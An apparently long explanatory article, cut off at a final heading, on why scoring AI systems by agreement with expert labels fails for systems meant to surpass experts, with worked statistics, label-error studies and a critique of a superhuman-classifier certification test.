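# Measuring AI Systems Meant to Surpass Experts When the Yardstick Is Agreement With Experts

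## What it means to score a system by agreement with experts

Developers commonly evaluate AI systems for expert work, such as reading medical scans or recommending treatments, by expert agreement. This is the share of cases in which the system gives the same answer, or takes the same action, as an expert or a panel of experts. The measure suits a system that is still learning to do what experts do, but is much less suitable for one meant to surpass them, because such a system has to disagree with experts somewhere and every disagreement lowers its score. Evaluators then need another way to tell whether a disagreement corrects an expert's mistake or is itself a mistake.

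David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, illustrates the difficulty with chess. Suppose it is 1970. The program Mac Hack VI plays decently and wins some tournaments, but it cannot compete with grandmasters, and its developers want to measure progress. They could ask grandmasters to grade the program's moves, or count how often it finds the move a grandmaster thinks best. Manheim argues that this would have worked for decades and would have ranked the programs about right. In the late 1990s it would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters play are not always the moves that win. A decade later every engine would have been stronger than every grader, and the grades would have meant nothing. The grades alone would not have revealed the turning point, since a program that starts to lose marks may be getting worse or may be seeing further than the grader.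 (Chess had a way out: programs can play one another, and a win needs no grader.)

Something close to this experiment took place in 1982, when Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec designed a test of 24 chess positions to rate both humans and machines. According to Kopec Chess Services, the player has two minutes per position to name up to four moves in order of preference. The designated best move earns a full point if listed first, half a point if second, and less if lower. The test remained a standard in computer chess for nearly twenty years, and by its designers' account it tracked the ratings of humans and programs reliably. But an answer key can be wrong. According to the preface to one of Kopec's books of test positions, which Master in Chess hosts as *Evaluate Positions Chess Book* (2025), computer analysis forced revisions, "with some embarrassment in a few cases", and some solutions had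 to change to fit "the harsh reality of the computer". A program that found the best move in one of those positions would have lost the point under the old key.

### Labels, standards and policies

An expert label is the answer an expert gives for a case, such as "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. The ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. Evaluators seldom have the ground truth, so they compare the system with a reference standard, which is whatever stands in for it, such as one expert's label, a panel's vote, a biopsy, or an event a year later. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) uses the term more strictly, reserving it for the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. If a developer has only a weaker method to compare against, the agency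 wants the developer to report the results as agreement, not accuracy.

Many systems recommend actions as well as giving answers. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as when to give radiotherapy after surgery. Policies are harder to check than labels. Manheim imagines a system that detects a cancer on a scan where no human can see one. It scores worse than the doctors at first, but the patient's diagnosis a year later shows that it was right, provided somebody goes back and checks. If a system recommends a treatment that doctors consider wrong, they will reject it, and nobody will observe what effect the treatment would have had.

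A study of brain tumour treatment is a typical example of agreement scoring. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, Tini, Novi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4, now an old model, summaries of 101 consecutive cases and asked whether to give radiotherapy. It matched the hospital's tumour board in 76% of cases, while an independent specialist matched the board in 90%. In 18 of the model's 24 disagreements with the board, it recommended radiotherapy and the board did not, which Tini and colleagues call an overtreatment bias. Yet the board often left out radiotherapy that published guidelines recommended. The researchers attribute this to experts fitting treatment to the patient. They may well be right, but the agreement figures cannot establish that, or whether any of those 18 patients would have done better with radiotherapy.

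### Why evaluators use agreement anyway

Agreement with experts is easy to measure because hospital records often already contain the experts' answers, whereas a study of patient outcomes can take years. An evaluator can also compute the score before anyone relies on the system.

The score is also informative for a system much weaker than its experts. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions an expert errs in 3 cases out of 100, a system errs in 30, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 31 cases, and the system will be wrong in about 29 of those. Counting disagreements is then nearly the same as counting the system's errors, so a gross failure is immediately visible.

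Lehner (2014), in *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings*, points out that anyone who estimates a system's accuracy from its agreement with experts assumes, usually without saying so, that the experts are better than the system. Lehner considers this a poor starting assumption, given the body of research in which simple algorithms outperform human experts at complex judgements.

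### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases with matching answers. It overstates how well people agree when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, two readers who each flag 10 of 100 scans as suspicious agree on 90 scans if they both flag 5, each flag another 5 alone, and both pass the remaining 85.

How much of that agreement would luck produce? If the two flagged scans independently, both would flag a given scan with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, gives the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could have been:

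kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the scale Tini and colleagues use, 0.44 counts as "moderate". Lehner says researchers normally require 0.7 before they rely on a set of expert ratings.

A reader who never flags anything also agrees 90% of the time with a reader who flags 10% of scans. Chance agreement for that pair is 90% too, so kappa is zero and the reader gets no credit for that agreement. This result depends on how chance agreement is defined. Lehner defines it as one divided by the number of possible answers, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question. Under that definition, the reader who never flags anything scores 0.80, the same as the two real readers.

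Neither version of kappa corrects for mistakes by the expert. The FDA guidance makes this plain with an invented example of 220 people who take a new test and an established comparator, and whose true condition a proper reference standard then settles:

| New test | Comparator | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
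| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%, but both are wrong about 7 of them, and comparing the tests only with each other cannot reveal those errors. The new test is right in 8 of the 9 disagreements. It is the better test overall, since it is right about 212 people and the comparator about 205. An evaluator who lacked the last two columns and trusted the comparator would count all 9 disagreements against the new test. When agreement is poor, the new test may be bad or it may be better than its comparator, and the FDA says there is "no statistical solution to determining which scenario is the true situation".

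### What a disagreement can be

When a system and an expert differ, the system may be right, the expert may be right, or the two answers may be equally good. An agreement score counts these cases alike. A beneficial disagreement is one in which the system's answer is more correct than the expert's or leads to a better result.

All of them occur in ordinary practice. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic where an AI system drew up recommendations before the doctor's video call. The system and the doctor agreed fully in 56.8% of visits, under a strict definition that covered diagnosis, prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. Expert physicians then graded both sets of recommendations on a four-point scale. The system got the higher grade in 20.8%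 of visits, the doctor in 11.3%, and the grades were equal in 67.9%. Visits with full agreement can account for at most 56.8 points of that 67.9%, so in at least 11% of all visits, about a quarter of the disagreements, the recommendations differed but got the same grade.

The reasons for the unequal grades are plausible. Doctors sometimes failed to order a urine culture for a patient with recurrent infections, and the system missed information that came out only in the video call, such as when a patient changed their story. The 20.8% figure still calls for some caution because the graders knew which recommendations came from the system, the company that built it paid for the study, its employees took part in the grading, and nobody followed up with the patients. The result is good evidence that the disagreements include mistakes by both doctors and the system, but weaker evidence about the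 proportions.

Agreement can also overstate how often experts reach the system's answer on their own, because an expert who defers to the system raises its score whether or not it is right. The clinic's doctors had access to the system's recommendations, though nobody recorded whether they looked. The same problem affects a much larger set of 102,059 virtual visits, in which clinicians chose the system's top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* treats that figure as concordance, not accuracy, because the clinicians had access to the system's output before they chose.

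When experts disagree, it is doubtful that a question has one correct label. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that an independent human expert also scores worse against the labels on questions where the labelling experts disagree. A low score on those questions may therefore reflect only their difficulty.

### Better than which experts?

"Better than experts" and "superhuman" have no fixed meaning. Manheim means far better than the top humans. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) requires only that a model outperform the average human annotator. The "Levels of AGI" scale grades progress towards artificial general intelligence. As reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), it runs through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults and reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform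 everyone. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the highest bar in *From AGI to ASI*, where a superintelligence has to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

Computer chess measured itself against the best human players (Regan, *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*). Tests of language understanding used a looser human standard. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that some "human baselines" averaged individuals' scores while others took a majority vote of four or five people. The human score on SQuAD1.1, a reading test, came from treating one worker's answer to each question as the human prediction and the other workers' answers as the ground truth. The best systems later beat this score by 8.3 points, which showed that they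 matched the other workers more often than a fellow worker did.

Whether a system outperforms experts can depend on whether it is compared with individuals or a panel. Suppose three readers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and err independently. Their majority vote is right on about 90%, so a system that is right on 85% beats each reader but loses to the panel. Real panels gain less if their members make the same mistakes, and Lehner cites evidence that teams who confer are often not much more accurate than one member picked at random. If the panel's vote is also the reference standard, the panel scores 100% by definition and no system can beat it.

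### Three imagined systems

Suppose three systems read the same scans as a group of radiologists. The first, the imitator, gives the radiologists' answer on every scan, so it misses any faint tumour they miss. The second, the improver, gives their answer most of the time and departs from it mostly where they are wrong, though a few of its departures are mistakes. The third, the arbitrary deviator, departs from their answer as often as the improver does, but on scans picked at random.

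A measure for systems meant to surpass experts must rank the improver first, the imitator second, and the arbitrary deviator last. The imitator is exactly as good as the radiologists. The deviator is worse because it departs from their answers at random, and competent radiologists are right on most scans. On a yes-or-no question, changing a right answer makes it wrong.

The imitator ranks first on expert agreement, with a perfect score. The improver and the deviator tie because they depart from the radiologists equally often. If an evaluator stopped counting disagreement against a system, the improver's score would rise, but the deviator's would rise just as much. Telling the two apart requires some evidence, beyond the expert's own answer, about which departures were right.

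## How agreement scores behave when experts make mistakes

On a yes-or-no task, three quantities determine how expert mistakes affect an agreement score: the expert's accuracy (p), the system's error rate on the cases the expert gets right (e), and the share of the expert's mistakes that the system repeats (s).

The system and the expert agree when both are right, which happens in p(1 − e) of all cases, and when both are wrong, which happens in (1 − p)s. The system is accurate when both are right and also when it avoids the expert's mistake, which happens in (1 − p)(1 − s). Therefore:

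agreement = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)s

accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)(1 − s)

agreement − accuracy = (1 − p)(2s − 1)

The system's errors, e, drop out of the last line. Agreement equals accuracy if the system repeats exactly half of the expert's mistakes. It is higher than accuracy if the system repeats more than half, and lower if it repeats fewer. If the expert is right 90% of the time, agreement can be up to ten percentage points above or below accuracy.

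Suppose p = 0.90 for the three imagined systems. The imitator is an imperfect copy of the expert, which errs on 2% of the cases the expert gets right and repeats 90% of the expert's mistakes. The improver errs on 4% of the cases the expert gets right but repeats only 20% of the mistakes. The arbitrary deviator copies the expert's answers and then flips 11.6% of them at random.

| System | e | s | Agreement | Accuracy |
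|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.892 |
| Improver | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| Arbitrary deviator | 0.116 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.807 |
| Perfect system | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

The imitator scores almost nine points higher than the improver on agreement, although it makes nearly twice as many errors. The deviator ties with the improver despite making more than three times as many errors. Even a perfect system scores seven points lower than the imitator. A system can score above 0.90 on this test only by repeating some of the expert's mistakes.

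A bonus for disagreement would not break the tie. To rank the improver above the imitator, the bonus would have to make a disagreement worth more than an agreement. The top score would then go to a system that contradicts the expert every time, which would be right on 10% of cases.

### Mistakes that a review of disagreements misses

The expert is wrong in 69% of the improver's disagreements and in only 10% of the deviator's. One remedy is to review the disagreements and correct any expert labels that are wrong.

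*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) tried this on 46 cases in which OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini labeled arguments about the minimum wage differently from the human annotators. The annotators were wrong in a significant portion of these cases, though the models were wrong in most. The study acknowledges that nobody checked the cases in which the models and the annotators agreed.

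The imitator disagrees with the expert on 2.8% of cases, and in 1.0% the expert is at fault. Reviewing only these disagreements misses the 9% of cases in which both are wrong. If an auditor reviews each system's disagreements separately and corrects the labels, the imitator still scores higher, at 98.2% to the improver's 96.4%. The auditor should instead pool the corrections and rescore both systems against them. The improver then comes out ahead, because its disagreements expose 80% of the expert's mistakes, including most of those the imitator repeats.

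Developers run into a related problem when they build a harder test from the cases that current systems fail. If they kept only the cases where the improver is marked wrong, 69% of the labels in the new test would be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are wrong in one part of ImageNet-Hard, a similar set of photographs that models tend to get wrong.

### When agreement is still a sound measure

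Agreement works well if the system's errors have nothing to do with the expert's. The system is then equally likely to err whether or not the expert does. Writing q for its accuracy:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

Agreement rises with the system's accuracy q whenever the expert's accuracy p exceeds one half, so better systems get better scores even from a mediocre expert. With p = 0.90, each extra point of accuracy adds 0.8 points of agreement. The score is still misleading if read as accuracy, because a perfect system scores 0.90 and a second expert as good as the first scores only 0.82.

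A ranking of models can stay nearly the same even when many labels are wrong. In *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the running time and memory use of computer programs, the researchers corrupted up to about 15% of the labels, and very few pairs of models changed places. Every model is scored against the same wrong labels, so much of their effect cancels when the models are compared.

It cancels only if the models repeat the labellers' mistakes about equally often. For any two systems scored against the same expert, the identity gives:

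accuracy gap = agreement gap − 2(1 − p)(s₁ − s₂)

The imitator leads the improver by 0.088 on agreement, but its s is 0.7 higher. Correcting for that subtracts 0.14, which puts the improver ahead by 0.052. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reached much the same conclusion about medical tests by simulation. Comparing two tests by the difference in their measured accuracy usually gave only a limited bias, even with an imperfect reference standard. The bias was strong only if one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not, which is the case when an evaluator compares an imitator with an improver.

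*RePOPE* (2025) relabelled an existing yes-or-no test, which asks models whether a given object is in a picture, and dropped the ambiguous questions. Some of the models with the best original scores, such as InternVL2.5-8B, fell to the bottom of the ranking. The original label errors were unevenly split between "yes" and "no" answers, so they favoured some models over others.

### Why systems repeat experts' mistakes

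*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* warns that we often cannot assume a system's errors are independent of errors in the reference standard, especially if both rely on the same phenomenon or process. Independent errors usually make measured accuracy too low, while strongly correlated errors make it too high.

A constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* illustrates the size of the effect. A new test detects 80% of infected people, while the comparison test detects 50% and never flags a healthy person. If the two tests miss people independently, scoring the new test against the comparison test gives the correct figure of 80%. If their results among infected people have a correlation of 0.4, it gives 96%, because the two tests tend to find the same people. Statisticians have methods for correcting such figures, but in the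 simulations of *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* all of them performed poorly when the test and the reference erred together, a situation they were not designed for.

One reason for shared errors is that some cases are hard for everyone. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of neural network to diagnose skin lesions from magnified photographs. All five misdiagnosed the same 823 images, where chance would have produced zero to three. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had got right. They were right on 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others. Mislabelling is an unlikely explanation, since laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed nearly all the labels whose origin the researchers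 could trace. However, choosing the easy images by the networks' success exaggerates the contrast. With eight possible diagnoses, the dermatologists and the networks could also both be wrong but give different answers.

A second reason is that the expert and the system often look at the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses AI that detects inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. If dentists label the same X-ray that the system reads, both will miss whatever the X-ray does not show. Basing the labels on a separate three-dimensional scan avoids this problem, but the scan detects only about 90% of the disease that tissue examination finds. Labels from the same X-ray are adequate if the developer claims only that the system finds what dentists can see on the X-ray.

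Training on expert labels adds to the problem. Suppose radiologists habitually dismiss a certain faint shadow that is in fact a tumour. Training images with that shadow are all labelled "harmless", and training penalises the system whenever it answers "tumour" for them. The system that fits these labels best will therefore dismiss the shadow too.

Slips, unlike habitual mistakes, follow no pattern that a system can learn. If a tired radiologist mislabels one obvious tumour in twenty, nothing in the image predicts which one, so "tumour" remains the best guess at the label. A system trained on such labels can therefore become more accurate than the people who supplied them. Training raises s for habitual mistakes but not for slips, so it matters which kind experts make. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that researchers too often treat labelling errors as random when many are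 structured, for example by an annotator's systematic tendencies or the ambiguity of particular cases.

Evidence that systems learn labellers' habits comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that crowd workers, not experts, sorted into 1,000 categories. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found 1,428 test images with a wrong label and a clear correction. They scored 34 networks on those images against both the wrong and the corrected labels. With the corrected labels, NASNet-large fell from 1st place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger networks had apparently learned the labellers' mistakes better. But the selection of images probably favoured the ResNet family, because the researchers used the predictions of ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, to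 find wrong labels and suggest corrections, which human reviewers then confirmed. On the full test set, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking, since these images were under 3% of the total.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and more thorough relabelling that does not depend on one network in this way. Trained annotators went through all 50,000 test images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. Scored against the new labels, networks trained on ImageNet's own labels gained 0.05 to 1.2 points, while multimodal language models, which depend less on those original labels, gained 5 to 6.

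The detailed results match the arithmetic well. Among images that show a single category, the ImageNet-trained network EVA-02 was right on 97% of those with a correct original label, and GPT-5.4 on 81%. Where the original label was wrong, EVA-02 was right on 36% and GPT-5.4 on 46%. EVA-02 has the lower e but does worse where the labellers made mistakes. It is still the better classifier overall, but its lead is about 14 points, down from the 19 points measured with the original labels. Some of GPT-5.4's gain may come from the relabelling itself, because the annotators could see anonymous suggestions from models, including multimodal ones in the later rounds.

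If the test labels contain the same habitual mistakes as the training labels, the agreement score does not reveal them. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes experiments in which models appeared to perform well even with 25% of the labels wrong, as long as the training and test data had the same errors. This is consistent with the identity, which puts agreement almost 25 points above accuracy when p = 0.75 and s is close to 1.

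### What a panel of experts adds

Evaluators often ask several experts and take the majority answer, which should raise p. Suppose three experts are each right on 90% of cases and err independently. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right on 97.2% of cases, so agreement with the panel can differ from accuracy by at most 2.8 points.

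Shared errors take away much of this gain. Suppose that all three experts get the same 5% of cases wrong and err independently on the rest. Each expert is still right on 90% of cases, but the majority is right on only 94.2%, about the same as the improver. Adding more experts of the same kind hardly helps, because no majority can be right on more than 95%.

A majority vote filters out individual slips but keeps the mistakes that most experts make. These are the worst mistakes to keep because they are the ones a system trained on expert labels is most likely to repeat. A panel can thus raise both p and s. Volkov and colleagues likewise note that majority votes among crowd workers reduce random errors but leave systematic biases. They also cite a finding that one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels for fine distinctions, such as those between similar species.

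Some evaluators bring in a senior expert to settle disagreements. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* recommends treating that person's answer as one more opinion, since another senior expert might have decided differently.

### Scoring against uncertain labels

A majority label also hides how divided the experts were. An image that six of ten experts call positive gets the same label as one that all ten call positive. Several groups have tried to keep this information in the score.

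In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) counted an image with six positive votes out of ten as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. They compared four image networks on nine tasks with skin lesions and chest X-rays. Scoring this way generally lowered the networks' scores and often changed their order, including first place. VGG-16, the oldest design of the four, came out best on several tasks. The rankings were more stable when the researchers resampled the annotations, which suggests that the change in order was more than noise.

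*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) developed a more elaborate version for diagnoses with many possible answers. Dermatologists ranked the most likely of 419 diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions. The usual method combines their rankings into a single best answer. Stutz and colleagues instead generated many sets of probabilities compatible with the rankings, given an assumed level of trust in the dermatologists, and scored each system against all of them.

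In one case, six dermatologists were split mainly between melanoma and a harmless growth of blood vessels. A system whose top three diagnoses left out melanoma scored 0.70 under one version of the method, and a system that included both diagnoses scored 1. In at least a quarter of the cases, the best answer was seriously uncertain, and the usual method typically overestimated performance. The results also depend on how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists, which cannot be determined from the rankings alone.

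These scores reduce the penalty for disagreeing with a divided panel. A system that is right when all ten experts are wrong still gets the full penalty, because the scores treat a unanimous answer as certain even when it is mistaken.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, from January 2026, explains why contested cases make poor tests. It models an expert as a biased coin. If 60% of experts give the majority answer, another expert from the same pool will match it 60% of the time, and the chance of that expert scoring 80 or more on 100 such cases is about 1 in 60,000. If 90% of experts give the majority answer, the chance is above 99%. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions scores about 50% either way, so on contested cases an expert doesn't score much higher than a guesser.

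The researchers checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for nine findings. They tested three other radiologists, GPT-5.1 and three versions of Google's Gemini against the majority labels. Across the findings, the three radiologists scored an average of 95% when the labelling panel was unanimous and 63% when it split three to two, close to the predicted 60%. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, GPT-5.1 scored 26 points below the radiologists on the unanimous cases (72% against 98%) but only 7 points below them on the most divided ones (60% against 67%), so a test made up of divided cases would have hidden most of the model's weakness.

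Gemini 3 nearly matched the radiologists at detecting enlarged hearts overall, with an F1 score of 0.66 against their 0.68. F1 combines the share of true cases a reader finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the 162 unanimous cases, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the radiologists scored 0.70. But only six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few images could account for much of the difference.

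The paper recommends reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement. This helps expose a weak system, but it is less clear that it helps identify a strong one, because the 60% figure applies to someone who answers as individual radiologists do. A system that had learned only to predict the panel's vote could beat every radiologist on the divided cases without being better at diagnosis.

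Reporting agreement separately for clear and contested cases can sometimes distinguish the improver from the deviator. Suppose the expert is right on 97.5% of clear cases, which make up four-fifths of the total, and on 60% of contested ones, so that p is still 0.90. If the improver's e and s are the same for both groups, it agrees with the expert on 94% of clear cases and 66% of contested ones. The deviator agrees on 88% of each. The two systems tie overall but differ within each group, and most of the improver's disagreements are on contested cases, where the expert is more often wrong.

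A system can also produce the improver's pattern just by being bad at contested cases. Suppose it copies the expert's answers but flips some at random, 6% of them on clear cases and 34% on contested ones. It gets the same agreement scores as the improver on both kinds of case, but its accuracy is about 84%, ten points lower than the improver's.

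## Showing that a system beats its annotators from agreement data alone

If a question has one correct answer, two experts who disagree about it cannot both be right. The rate at which experts disagree therefore limits how accurate they can be, and an evaluator can calculate that limit without knowing the correct answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* builds a test on this idea. It calculates an upper limit on the average accuracy of the annotators, the people who labelled the cases, and a lower limit on the accuracy of the system. If the system's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the test certifies the system as better than the average annotator.

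### How the test works

The maximum comes from the annotators' agreement with each other. Two annotators agree on every case that both get right, so their agreement is at least the share of such cases. The test assumes that an annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right on the cases another annotator gets right. This is plausible, since easy cases tend to be easy for everyone. It follows that:

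agreement between A and B ≥ share of cases both get right ≥ (accuracy of A) × (accuracy of B)

Averaged over all pairings of annotators, the right-hand side becomes the square of their average accuracy. Taking the square root gives the maximum:

average annotator's accuracy ≤ √(average pairwise agreement)

Strictly, the average must include each annotator's pairing with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement. With few annotators, this raises the maximum noticeably, so the paper also reports an approximate version without the self-pairings. The two versions converge as the number of annotators grows. The approximate maximum can be too low if annotators differ greatly in skill. For example, if one annotator is always right and another guesses on yes-or-no questions, they agree half the time. This gives a maximum of 0.71, which is below their average accuracy of 0.75.

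The system's minimum is its agreement with a pooled label, such as the annotators' majority vote. When the pooled label is right, a system that agrees with it is right too. When the pooled label is wrong, a system that agrees with it repeats the mistake. The test's second assumption is that, on the cases where the pooled label is wrong, the system gives the correct answer at least as often as it repeats the mistake. Then:

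agreement = share both get right + share where the system repeats the mistake

≤ share both get right + share where only the system is right = system's accuracy

The paper calls this assumption "rather mild", because even random guessing satisfies it.

### An example with three annotators

Suppose three annotators are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and err independently. Two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, so the approximate maximum is √0.82, or about 0.906, which is very close to their true accuracy. The strict maximum is 0.938.

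A perfect system agrees with any one annotator on 90% of cases. Its minimum is 0.900, below 0.906, so the test does not certify it. But the majority of the three annotators is right on 97.2% of cases, as calculated earlier, so a perfect system scores 0.972 against the majority label and passes both versions. The test needs pooled labels because a perfect system's score cannot exceed the accuracy of the labels.

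The test also misses systems that are only slightly better than the annotators. A system whose errors are independent of theirs has to be right on about 93% of cases to pass the approximate version here, and on over 96% to pass the strict one.

### The original results

The researchers first tried the test on two tasks with known answers. They generated 100 images for each task, with 20 to 40 coloured shapes per image, and asked ten crowd workers which colour or which shape was the most common. The workers averaged 84% on colours and 54% on shapes. The researchers tested two object detectors that counted the shapes, a strong one trained on 512 generated images and a weak one trained on 128. The strong detector passed once the researchers pooled labels from more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes.

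Both assumptions held. For example, a worker was right about shapes 59% of the time when another worker was right, compared with 54% overall. Where the pooled shape label was wrong, the strong detector was right 89.5% of the time and the weak one 57.9%. The evidence for the weak detector is thin, because these percentages could come from as few as 19 images.

The researchers then applied the test to published results on two language benchmarks. In SST-2, three annotators labelled each of 1,821 test sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In SNLI, five annotators labelled each of 10,000 test pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

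| Benchmark | Annotators' maximum, approximate | Annotators' maximum, strict | System | System's minimum | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.939 | 0.960 | BERT-large | 0.949 | below 0 |
| SST-2 | 0.939 | 0.960 | StructBERT | 0.971 | 0.621 |
| SNLI | 0.879 | 0.904 | Pretrained transformer (2018) | 0.899 | 0.927 |
| SNLI | 0.879 | 0.904 | SemBERT | 0.919 | 0.9999 |

These systems date from 2018 to 2020 and are now of historical interest. All four exceed the approximate maximum, but only StructBERT and SemBERT exceed the strict one. On a version of the sentiment task with five possible answers, the best system agreed with the labels on 59.1% of sentences, below both the approximate maximum of 66.0% and the strict maximum of 79.0%.

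The confidence score is a guaranteed minimum for the confidence that the system beats the annotators, given the number of test cases. A score below zero guarantees nothing. The scores in the table use the approximate maximum, and using the strict maximum in the same formulas lowers SemBERT's score to about 0.71 and StructBERT's to below zero. The formulas are cautious, so this does not mean StructBERT was worse than the annotators, but the statistical evidence was weaker than the published scores suggest. The scores account only for chance in the choice of test cases, not for the possibility that either assumption is false.

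### What happens if the system repeats the annotators' mistakes

On a yes-or-no task, the second assumption means that the system repeats at most half of the pooled label's mistakes, and half is the rate for random guessing. Agreement with the labels is no higher than accuracy exactly when this condition holds. The imitator repeats 90% of the mistakes, so its agreement is higher than its accuracy.

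This assumption was more likely to hold on the toy tasks. The crowd workers labelled only the test images, so the detectors could not learn the workers' mistakes. The language systems, however, were trained on examples labelled by crowd workers. On the language tasks, nobody knew how often the pooled labels were wrong or how often the systems repeated the errors.

A violation can reverse the result. Suppose three radiologists are always right on 80% of scans. The other 20% contain a misleading shadow, and each radiologist has only a one-in-five chance of reading such a scan correctly, independently of the other two. Each is therefore right on 84% of scans. Any two agree on 93.6%, so the annotators' maximum is 0.967, or 0.978 in the strict version.

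A system that reads every clear scan correctly and every misleading scan incorrectly agrees with the majority of the radiologists on 97.9% of all scans, because the majority is also wrong on about 90% of the misleading ones. The system passes even the strict version of the test, although it is right on only 80% of scans, which is worse than the average radiologist. A perfect system agrees with the majority on only 82.1% of scans and fails. The first assumption holds throughout this example, so both wrong results are due entirely to the failure of the second.

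Even modest shared error among the experts can make a perfect system fail the test. In the earlier example of three experts who all get the same 5% of cases wrong, two experts agree on 90.5% of cases and the maximum is 0.951. The experts' majority is right on only 94.2% of cases, so a perfect system scores 0.942 and fails.

The paper recommends checking the assumptions on a small set of cases with known answers. But the second assumption concerns only cases where the pooled label is wrong. If 2.8% of pooled labels are wrong, as in the first example, 1,000 cases with known answers would include only about 28 that test this assumption. With 1,000 known answers, an evaluator could measure the system's accuracy directly.

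The certificate also compares the system only with the average annotator. The test cannot show that any system beats the panel, because it measures the system only by its agreement with the panel's own label. A system that copied the majority vote would score 1.000 and pass.

### Testing whether experts share errors

An evaluator can test whether experts' errors are independent if there is a reference to compare their judgments with. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten researchers, who each looked at the same 200 pairs of materials and judged which material in each pair had the flatter "band" near a particular energy. Flat bands are a feature of a material's electronic structure that can lead to unusual magnetism or superconductivity. The reference was a numerical score for flatness.

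If two experts depart from the reference at rates d₁ and d₂, and do so independently, they should disagree with each other at a rate of:

d₁(1 − d₂) + d₂(1 − d₁)

If two experts each depart from the score on 20% of pairs, and their departures are independent, they should disagree with each other on 32% of pairs. If they disagree less often, their departures coincide more often than they would by chance. Okabe and colleagues found less disagreement than expected under independence for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts.

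This count is not conclusive, because some comparisons are harder than others. Experts who find the same comparisons hard will tend to depart from the score on the same ones, even if each is only guessing. To account for this, the researchers grouped the comparisons by how far apart the two materials' scores were and made the prediction separately within each group. The experts still disagreed less than predicted, by an average of 7.5 percentage points with ten groups.

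They then simulated experts for whom a hard comparison could at worst become a coin toss. These simulations produced an average gap of 3.6 points, because the groups captured difficulty only partly, and none of the 400 reached 7.5. The count of 44 out of 45 appeared in 4 to 9% of simulations, so the evidence for a shared departure is the size of the gap. At least 80% of the votes also went against the score on six comparisons, compared with the 0.48 expected from the simulations.

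Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts share a criterion that the score leaves out, such as whether a band is flat over only part of its length. This is reasonable, but a bias shared by all ten experts would produce the same statistics. The test detects shared departures from a reference, but it can't show whether the experts or the reference are right. For radiologists, the reference could be a sample of cases with biopsy results. A gap larger than difficulty explains would then be evidence of shared error, and a reason not to treat the majority label as nearly correct.

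### Is agreement between experts a ceiling?

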